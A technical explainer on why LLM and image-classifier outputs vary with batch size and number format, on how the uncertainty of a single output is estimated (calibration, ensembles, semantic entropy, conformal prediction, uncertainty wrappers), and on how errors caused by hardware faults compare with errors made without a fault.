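1. **Load and batch size.** The batch of requests that a server processes together grows when the server is busy, and requests join and leave it between one token and the next.
2. **Batch size and order.** The GPU programs for single operations, called kernels, divide the work differently for small and large batches. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with two cores and rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, the kernel gives each core half of it, so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes a + b + c + d. With the numbers above, a user would get 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.
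3. **Order and scores.** The rounding differences pass through the layers and slightly change the logits.
4. **Scores and tokens.** If the two leading tokens are close enough, the second overtakes the first.
5. **Tokens and text.** The model continues from a different token, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

Other users' requests affect the result only through their number and size; in Cankaya's experiments, their contents never affected it. For prompts above about 4,000 tokens, even the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt, because the software then always divided the work the same way.

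The fourth link has an exact condition, which Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state as a proposition. Let z be the logits in one run and Δz their change in another. If token 1 led in the first run, it loses the lead if and only if, for some other token v,

Δz(v) − Δz(1) > z(1) − z(v)

The left side is how much v gained on the leader, and the right side is how far behind v was. In the street-camera example, "cyclist" was 0.5 behind "pedestrian" and gained 0.6, so the output changed. Rounding usually moves the logits far less, so it changes the output only where the gap is small.

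Yuan and colleagues recorded one such change. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding differences that began in the last digit had moved the probability of "know" by about three percentage points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 and 1 varied negligibly.

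Individual tokens rarely change, but an answer has hundreds of tokens, and one change is enough to make the answer different. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, processed 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size, with 512 tokens per answer. For most requests, the first few hundred tokens matched. After the first mismatch, most pairs of answers had almost no further stretch of text in common.

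The test by Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect of the whole chain. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference did not introduce a factual error.

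The effect is easier to judge when a program can check the answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that pictures from image generators with a fixed seed also depend on the batch, and Thinking Machines Lab expects the same effect on servers that use chips other than GPUs. A camera network in a car is easier to keep repeatable if it always processes one frame at a time on the same chip with the same software. But its supplier may test it in big batches on a large data-centre GPU and then install it on a small chip. An image with a tiny margin could then get one label in the test and another on the road.

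### How much the accuracy moves

Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect test scores. They ran four language models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AIME'24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32.

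AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and the 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems. The percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. A score from a single run on so few problems is unreliable on any hardware. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere in their text.

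Reasoning models' answers vary more because they write long chains of intermediate steps, which contain more near-ties between possible next tokens. The length of this model's answer to the same AIME'24 problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that doesn't write such chains, the standard deviation was about 210 tokens for length and 1.71 points for accuracy.

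The zero for FP32 is not a guarantee either. On MATH500, 2.2% of answers still diverged in FP32, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The advantage of FP32 is less clear with random sampling. When averaged over 64 sampled runs per configuration on AIME'24, this model's scores varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), a reversal the researchers attribute to the small number of problems.

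In work from September 2026, Du and colleagues tested six small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, on the same GPU and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16. Operators routinely make this change, sometimes without noticing, because a software library may pick the format by default. Repeated runs within one format were identical to the last bit, but 49% to 100% of the answers differed between formats, depending on the model and the test.

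Much of this variation did not show up in the overall accuracy. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but only 18 of these were the same problems. It got nine right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so changing the format changed whether the answer was correct on 19 problems. Llama-3.2-3B, which got 66% right, had only two such problems in a hundred. The 19% may therefore be typical of a model working near the limit of its ability.

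The margin between the two leading logits explains which answers changed. In a separate test of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers differed between the formats. In 30 of those 59, BF16 had rounded the two leading logits to the same number at the point where the answers diverged, so the median margin was zero. In the answers that stayed the same, the median margin was about 5.9. The rounding error inside the network was about the same in both groups.

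### Making the outputs repeatable

The direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the example with four numbers, it would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the row is no faster. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) and repeated the Feynman test, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

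Making outputs repeatable slows the software down, because kernels vary the order of operations to run faster. On one GPU with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel, which is still 61.5% longer than with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for the server program SGLang, which builds on the same kernels.

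This slowdown affects every request in a batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Later systems therefore try to keep the fast kernels. The figures in the table come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

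| System | How it keeps the output the same | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | Generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in groups of fixed size, and goes back if one differs | Cost grows with the share of requests that need repeatable answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Processes each prompt alone, then fills up every later batch to one fixed size with dummy entries | 32.6 ms per step, against 19.4 ms for standard kernels and 88.4 ms for batch-invariant ones |
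| Xin and colleagues | Uses fast kernels that are already batch-invariant, and fixes the settings by which the server chooses among them | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the servers' own repeatable modes |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal.

These methods don't cover a change of machine. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only with the same weights, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs, and that it doesn't cover a change of number format. Computing everything in FP32 helps keep outputs consistent across machines, but Yuan and colleagues say it takes twice the memory and twice the time. They propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication, which needs 34% less memory than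 full FP32.

Recomputing only the near-ties takes less computation. Du and colleagues recomputed the last step of the network in FP32 whenever the two leading logits were less than 0.001 apart, which happened at about 1% of tokens. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of identical answers on mathematics problems from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing that step for every token took about two and a half times as long and reached only 60%, because it also changed tokens on which the formats had agreed. The benefit disappeared at a batch size of eight. *MarginGate* (2026) applies the same idea to batching by running the check by Gond and colleagues only where the margin is small.

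### Is repeatability the right goal?

The case for repeatability is strongest after something has gone wrong. Suppose a medical assistant told a patient to take twice the safe dose, and the operator has a log of the conversation. An investigator who reruns the request and gets a harmless answer can't tell whether someone altered the log, the software has changed, or the batch was a different size. A repeatable system rules out the third explanation. Developers also need repeatability to reproduce bugs, and engineers need it to find hardware faults by comparing an output with one from a fault-free run.

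An operator may not need special kernels to make results reproducible. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that recording the batch size for each forward pass, along with the hardware and software, is enough for an inspector to recompute the result to the last bit. He built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and does this for several types of GPU. He intends it for an agreement between rival countries to limit AI development, where one side might hide secret computations behind supposedly random rounding differences. An inspector who knows the batch size could treat any unexplained bit as evidence of such computations.

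Repeatability also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. The server that generates the answers and the training program round differently, so the trainer works with slightly wrong probabilities. In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Xin and colleagues, training collapsed with this mismatch and stayed stable when the two programs' results matched bit for bit. Thinking Machines Lab also kept training stable without exact agreement by using a statistical correction. Exact agreement can slow training, and in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* the run with matching bits was 2.4 times slower.

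Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, which a single fixed answer per prompt hides. Their main safety concern is rare, dangerous outputs, which a deterministic test can miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 100 draws, repeating a greedy test will probably never reveal it. With 300 random draws, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Joshi and colleagues would rather ask for "distributional reproducibility", meaning that the frequencies of different answers stay the same, and "semantic stability", meaning that the content stays the same even if the wording doesn't.

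Testing a model at temperature 0 can make its average score less precise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. If a tester averages many sampled answers to each question, the question scores have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, every score becomes 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4, so the tester needs three times as many questions for an equally precise average. *GYROval* cites the same two figures from the statistician Miller, who advises against testing at temperature 0.

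But most of these objections apply to greedy decoding, which batch-invariant kernels don't require. LMSYS lets users set a seed for each request, which makes a random draw repeatable at any temperature. A tester can run a prompt with 300 seeds, measure how often the answer is dangerous, and replay any case exactly. Rounding noise is a poor substitute for such a test because it reveals alternatives only where two tokens nearly tie, and how often each one appears depends on server traffic.

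The main conflict is over whether repeatability is worth slower kernels. A deployed chatbot that samples its answers gains little from them in ordinary use, and Gond and colleagues would reserve repeatability for tasks such as auditing and evaluation. An operator who follows this advice must either decide in advance which conversations might need an audit or record the batch sizes for all of them.

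### Repeatable but wrong

Neither side of this dispute claims that a repeatable output is correct. Fixing the order of additions selects one of several roundings, which is no more likely than the others to lead to the right answer. In the comparison of BF16 and FP16, outputs were perfectly repeatable in each format, but each format produced wrong answers to nine or ten problems that were answered correctly in the other.

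Temperature 0 doesn't ensure the best answer either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, and temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them. In the rest, a higher temperature did better, usually by a small amount.

Perfect repeatability can make an error harder for a safety engineer to notice. When a network alternates between "pedestrian" and "signpost" on the same image, the engineer can at least see that the margin is small. But a network that outputs "signpost" 1,000 times out of 1,000 for the same image of a pedestrian passes every test of repeatability, despite being wrong each time.

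## How is the uncertainty of a single output estimated, and how good are the estimates?

A network that mislabels the same pedestrian as a signpost every time may still give that label a low confidence score, such as 0.4. A car could slow down in response to a low score, provided that low scores usually go with wrong outputs. Engineers can estimate the uncertainty of an output by reading this score, running several networks, or applying a statistical procedure to the network's outputs. The methods differ in how much computation they need, and only some come with a guarantee.

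### The softmax score

The confidence score of the winning class is the estimate that needs the least extra computation, because the network already produces it. Aravantinos and Schlicht list some variants, including the margin and 1 minus the winning score. The latter gives the street-camera image an uncertainty of 0.41.

Such a score can mislead. *Uncertainties we can rely on*, an introduction by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a network trained only on dogs and domestic cats. The network will probably label a jaguar "domestic cat" with a very high score, because a jaguar looks much more like a cat than like a dog.

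### Calibration

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p,

P(output is right | score = p) = p

Of 100 outputs with a score of 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. Exact scores rarely repeat, so a tester sorts the outputs into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

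ECE = (n_1/n) × |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here M is the number of bins, n the number of outputs, n_1 the number in the first bin, acc_1 the share of those that are right, and conf_1 their average score. Suppose a test produces 1,000 outputs with only two different scores:

| Score | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
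| 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The network is overconfident, with scores seven percentage points too high on average. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.10.

Fraunhofer uses a looser definition that compares only the overall averages. If 310 of the 400 lower-scoring outputs had been right, the average score and the share of right outputs would both be 0.85, and the network would meet this definition. But its high-scoring outputs would be wrong 10% of the time, twice as often as a score of 0.95 implies. The ECE would be 0.06, because it uses the size of each bin's gap regardless of direction, though gaps can still cancel out within a single bin.

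### How a good average hides confident errors

Calibration is measured over all the outputs that share a score, so it can't show what the wrong ones have in common. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a score of 0.99 and 990 of them are right. The calibration error is zero, even if the ten errors are the only ten wheelchair users in the test set and the network is wrong about all of them.

A score can be calibrated and still not help in deciding which outputs to doubt. For example, a network that is right 90% of the time and gives every output the same score of 0.90 has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also measure how well an estimate separates right outputs from wrong ones, usually with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect estimate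 has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Temperature scaling

Calibration became a standard topic in deep learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared older and newer image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. The researchers linked overconfidence to larger networks and weaker safeguards against overfitting, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

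Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, still describe modern classifiers as accurate but often overconfident. They add that the cause is probably more complicated than model size, since theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration doesn't steadily worsen as a model grows.

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, temperature scaling, is the same operation as the temperature setting for language models, but with a value fitted to data:

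1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, known as the calibration set.
2. Run the network on them and store the logits.
3. Find the single number T for which the logits divided by T give the correct labels the highest probability overall.
4. Divide all later logits by that T before the softmax step.

With T = 2, the street-camera scores of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 become 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14. The order of the classes never changes, so the network still outputs "pedestrian" and its accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, this method reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and finding T takes a fraction of a second. A more flexible method with over 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small calibration set.

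Temperature scaling can fail for very accurate networks. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every winning score into 1. A network with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting 100 calibration images all right by luck, and temperature scaling would then make it more overconfident. One of their remedies is to forbid any temperature below 1.

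A single temperature also can't identify individual errors. With two classes, it leaves the outputs in the same order of confidence, so a wrong output with the highest score keeps the highest score. The fitted value is suitable only for data like the calibration set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data.

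### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, trained separately with different random seeds. Each network processes the input, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. If five networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.25, the ensemble's score is 0.70. The average drops when the networks disagree, and the spread between them is the usual basis for estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one.

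Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off parts of a network, and engineers normally use it only during training. With this method they leave it on, run the same input several times with different parts switched off, and average the results. Training takes no more computation than usual, but running each image ten times at 30 images per second means 300 runs per second. Aravantinos and Schlicht warn about the computing power this needs and the delay it causes on the small computers built into vehicles.

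*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. The tests used ordinary and heavily corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. BatchEnsemble is a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
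|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

On ordinary images, the deep ensemble's calibration error was less than one percentage point. On the corrupted images it was still the best-calibrated method, but its confidence scores differed from the share of correct outputs by about 21 percentage points on average. An engineer who had checked calibration only on ordinary images would have greatly underestimated this error.

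The researchers also gave the networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and used the uncertainty to tell these photographs from ordinary test images. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.924. Dropout, at 0.884, did no better than the single network, at 0.893.

BatchEnsemble's members were almost identical. On ordinary images, a measure of their disagreement was 0.002, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Low disagreement in such an ensemble therefore doesn't show that the answer is certain. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results, and attribute most of the difference to the inventors' larger networks and longer training.

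Deep ensembles aren't always the best calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that predict how a car's bumper beam behaves in simulated crashes. An ensemble of ten networks had a smaller average error than a dropout network, 2.89% against 4.50%. But the ensemble understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, judged by how often its predicted ranges contained the true value. The dropout network's ranges covered the true values fully, and it needed a tenth as much training. The beam had only two variable dimensions, and the study suggests that more varied shapes might have made the ten networks differ more. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports a milder version of this result for networks that label every pixel of an image, where ensembles of four came first on most measures but not on calibration.

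Choosing between these methods therefore requires testing them on the task's own data. Averaging also doesn't help with errors that all the networks share, such as the wrong answers that two of the ResNet-50 copies both gave.

### Semantic entropy for language models

Language models compute a softmax score for every token, but a user wants to know whether the whole answer is right. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration on the next token from calibration on answers to questions. They report that models are fairly well calibrated in both ways after their first training on large amounts of text. Later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, both common in today's chatbots, worsen this calibration.

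The scores of an answer's tokens also mix two kinds of doubt. A model may be unsure which fact is true or only unsure how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different outputs with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure only the doubt about meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question at random. They used ten.
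2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised network checks.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, uses a simple version in which a group's share is the number of answers in it divided by the total number of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, of which seven mean G12C and three mean G12D. The semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, whereas treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits. If all ten meant G12C, the semantic entropy would be 0, but treating each wording separately would still give 3.32 bits.

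This version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose probabilities are secret, but it requires extra sampling. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the computation at five to ten times that of one answer, and mentions trained "probes" that avoid the extra sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's internal values in a single run.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than current models. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy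 of new answers to each question.

In newer results, grouping answers by meaning helps less consistently. In tests reported in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy beat entropy computed without grouping in all six comparisons on one set of questions, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 against 0.72 to 0.77. On another set it did worse in all six, with 0.82 to 0.84 against 0.85 to 0.88.

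Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the seed. If a model has learned a common misconception, it will give the same wrong answer ten times and the entropy will be zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The test used five samples per question, and more might have raised the AUROC a little. Probes trained on the model's internal values reached 0.77 to 0.92, but they need labelled examples. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a method of that kind got worse when the questions differed from its training data.

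Some questions can make the estimate too high or too low. If a user asks for the name of a French river, ten answers may include the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône, so the entropy is high although every answer is right. If a user asks when the war ended without saying which war, a model may pick one war and give its date ten times, so the entropy is low although the question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found both effects in several kinds of uncertainty estimate. Some models did better on ambiguous questions when asked to state their uncertainty in words.

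Grouping adds its own errors. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in different groups, so a consistent answer looked uncertain. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. The most common mistake was putting long-winded refusals to answer in separate groups.

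### Split conformal prediction

The methods so far don't limit how wrong the uncertainty estimate itself can be. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) makes this point about training a second network to estimate the errors of the first, since the second may be unreliable too. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any network, replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

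The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a team wants sets that contain the right class at least 90% of the time, so that the allowed failure rate α is 0.1:

1. Train the network as usual, and keep 99 labelled images aside as a calibration set.
2. For each of the 99, compute 1 minus the network's score for the correct class. A high value means that the network gave the truth a low score.
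3. Sort the 99 values from low to high and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new image, output every class whose score is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

The street-camera image, with scores of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. An image with a score of 0.97 for "pedestrian" gets {pedestrian} alone. A larger set therefore indicates a more uncertain output. The method adds almost no computation once the network is trained.

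The guarantee, as ANITI (2024), an AI research institute in Toulouse, presents it, is

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α

where X_new is the new input, Y_new its correct class and C(X_new) the predicted set. The proof is short. Compute the value in step 2 for the new image as well, which makes 100 values. If the new image is of the same kind as the other 99, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right class whenever that value is no higher than the threshold, and the chance of this is at least 90 in 100. The argument doesn't depend on the network being good. A poor network gets the same coverage, but its sets are large and may contain every class.

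"Of the same kind" here means that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, so every order of the same images is equally probable. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy this. Calibration images from July and a new image from January are not exchangeable, nor are 99 successive frames from one street followed by a frame from another. A team can't confirm exchangeability from the calibration set alone, because that set contains nothing from the new situation.

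The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. For any one set of 99 images, the coverage may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points if no two values are equal. With 9,999 images, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points.

### Average coverage and coverage case by case

A more serious limit remains even with endless calibration data. Suppose nine tenths of a car's images are easy and one tenth are hard, such as people at dusk. If the sets contain the right class for 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones, the average is

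0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90

The guarantee holds exactly, but the car misses the right class for more than half of the people at dusk. Of the 100 misses in 1,000 images, 55 come from the 100 hard images. The documentation of MAPIE, a widely available program for conformal prediction, therefore describes coverage as "marginal", the statistical term for an average over all inputs.

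Coverage of at least 90% for each individual input is called conditional coverage. Statisticians have proved that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it for every possible source of data and still give informative sets. A method with this guarantee would have to include each class, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 90% at almost every input. Random sets that ignored the image would do as well. For numerical outputs, the predicted ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. Mattei and Loureiro cite Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) for the theoretical limits on uncertainty estimation.

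This is because a finite calibration set almost never contains the exact image that the car sees next. The true label of that image, and of images very close to it, could be different without changing the calibration data. A method that must be right for every possible source of data has to allow for this, so it can't exclude any class with much confidence.

The theorem rules out only an exact guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data. Engineers can still guarantee coverage for a few groups defined beforehand, such as daylight and dusk, by calculating a separate threshold for each. Each group needs its own calibration images, and the guarantee again holds only on average within the group.

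### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, also work with groups, but their method estimates the error rate of a single label. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* explains how developers build the part of the wrapper that rates the current input:

1. They list conditions that could affect the input, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian, and choose a way to measure each one. A rain sensor would do for rain.
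2. They run the network on labelled examples and note whether each output is right. A program then builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the distance more than 15 metres?", which sorts the examples into groups with similar error rates.
3. They run the network on new labelled examples that represent the intended use, count the errors in each group, and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
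4. In use, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and combines its bound with the scope check.

A high confidence level makes it unlikely that a lucky sample will produce too low a bound on the error rate. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) used a traffic-sign network with an accuracy of 91.7%, at least 200 examples in every group, and a confidence level of 0.999. If a group of 200 had no errors, the usual binomial calculation would still give an upper bound of 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 3.4%. With 2,000 examples and no errors, the bound would be about 0.35%, and much lower bounds would need far more tests.

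The high confidence level also helps when the tree has many groups. With 20 groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be well over half at a confidence level of 0.95, but is at most 2% at 0.999.

A reviewer can read the tree, which is useful for safety work. An engineer who sees a bound of 8% can trace it to "rain, more than 15 metres away" and decide whether that makes sense. The drawback is that the tree has sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres may get very different bounds although the images hardly differ. The 2022 study tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, had the best overall Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). They took longer to run and were harder to interpret, and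 some components of the score got worse.

The bound applies to the group as a whole. If the tree doesn't split on height, the network may miss children much more often than adults in the group "dry, daylight, under 15 metres", and the bound would still be correct. The calibration examples also have to represent the conditions within each group. If the examples in a group called "rain" all come from light drizzle, they give no valid bound for a downpour.

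Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, link confidence to the surroundings in a different way. For a car that parks itself, they start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace which conditions could contribute to it. Light, fog, rain and speed go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that the car updates from its sensors. The network produces an estimate of safe behaviour and the variance of that estimate. Unlike a wrapper's bound, this estimate depends on engineers having modelled the causes correctly.

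### What each method promises

The methods suit different decisions. A fleet operator planning for a million images can use an average, but a car approaching a pedestrian needs an estimate for that particular situation.

| Method | What it promises | Who can use it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | No guarantee | A program that needs a quick estimate at no extra cost | Low scores go with errors on this task |
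| Temperature scaling | No guarantee, but usually a better match between scores and accuracy on average | Someone planning for many outputs | New inputs resemble the calibration set |
| Deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout | No guarantee, but often better scores than one run of one network | A system with computing power to spare | The networks or runs disagree where they are wrong |
| Semantic entropy | No guarantee, but a measure of how much an answer's meaning varies | A reader deciding which answers to check | Wrong answers vary more than right ones |
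| Split conformal prediction | The set contains the right class with a chosen probability, on average | A system that can act on several possible classes | Calibration data and new inputs are exchangeable |
| Uncertainty wrapper | The error rate in the current group is below a bound, at a stated confidence level | An engineer who needs a figure for one label in a known situation | Calibration data represent the intended use in each group |

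*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the last two methods with an estimate from inside the network. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single labels, a task for which conformal prediction wasn't designed. For sets of labels, a combination of the two did best, both at adapting the sets to the input and at keeping coverage consistent across different cases. The researchers work at the institute that developed the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

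## How do errors without a fault compare with errors caused by hardware faults?

Duplicating a circuit to protect it against bit flips roughly doubles its area, and software protection can slow a network by up to 48%. If the network misreads a quarter of its images even without a hardware fault, an engineer may wonder whether the protection is worth having. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues tried to answer this in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022) by comparing errors with and without a fault according to how much they would matter to a self-driving car.

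### Errors that would matter to a car

A car that mistakes a bus for a taxi will probably still brake, but one that mistakes the bus for an albatross may not. Laskar and colleagues expected intrinsic errors to resemble the first mistake and fault-induced errors the second. They tested this on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They sorted the classes into groups, and the groups into two sets. For ImageNet these were:

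| Set | Groups |
|---|---|
| A | People, two-wheelers, four-wheelers, emergency vehicles, big animals, buildings and landforms |
| B | Small animals, tools and household objects, birds and aircraft, water vehicles |

An error is safety-critical if the correct class is in set A and the network outputs a class from a different group in set A or any class in set B. Under this rule, mistaking a boy for a girl is harmless, but mistaking him for a car or a flower is critical. Mistaking a flower for a boy is harmless because the vehicle would only drive too cautiously.

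The study used 30 classifiers, but five of them read traffic signs and served only to show that the fault-injection tool worked on such networks. The comparison of critical errors therefore covers 25. For each network, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran about 10,000 test images without a fault, compared the outputs with the labels, and sorted the errors into critical and harmless ones.
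2. They chose a random number in the output of a random layer, flipped one of its bits, and let the computation continue. They did this 3,000 times on images that the network had classified correctly. The reported percentages imply another 3,000 times on images it had got wrong.
3. They sorted the changed predictions by the same rule, with the golden prediction in place of the right class.

Without faults, the networks misclassified 20% to 30% of the ImageNet images, and under 10% of these errors were critical. The bit flips changed only 1% to 4% of predictions, but about 26% of these changes were critical, 4.1 times the fault-free share. On CIFAR-100, the critical share with faults was about 37%, 2.3 times the fault-free share, so the fault-free share must have been about 16%.

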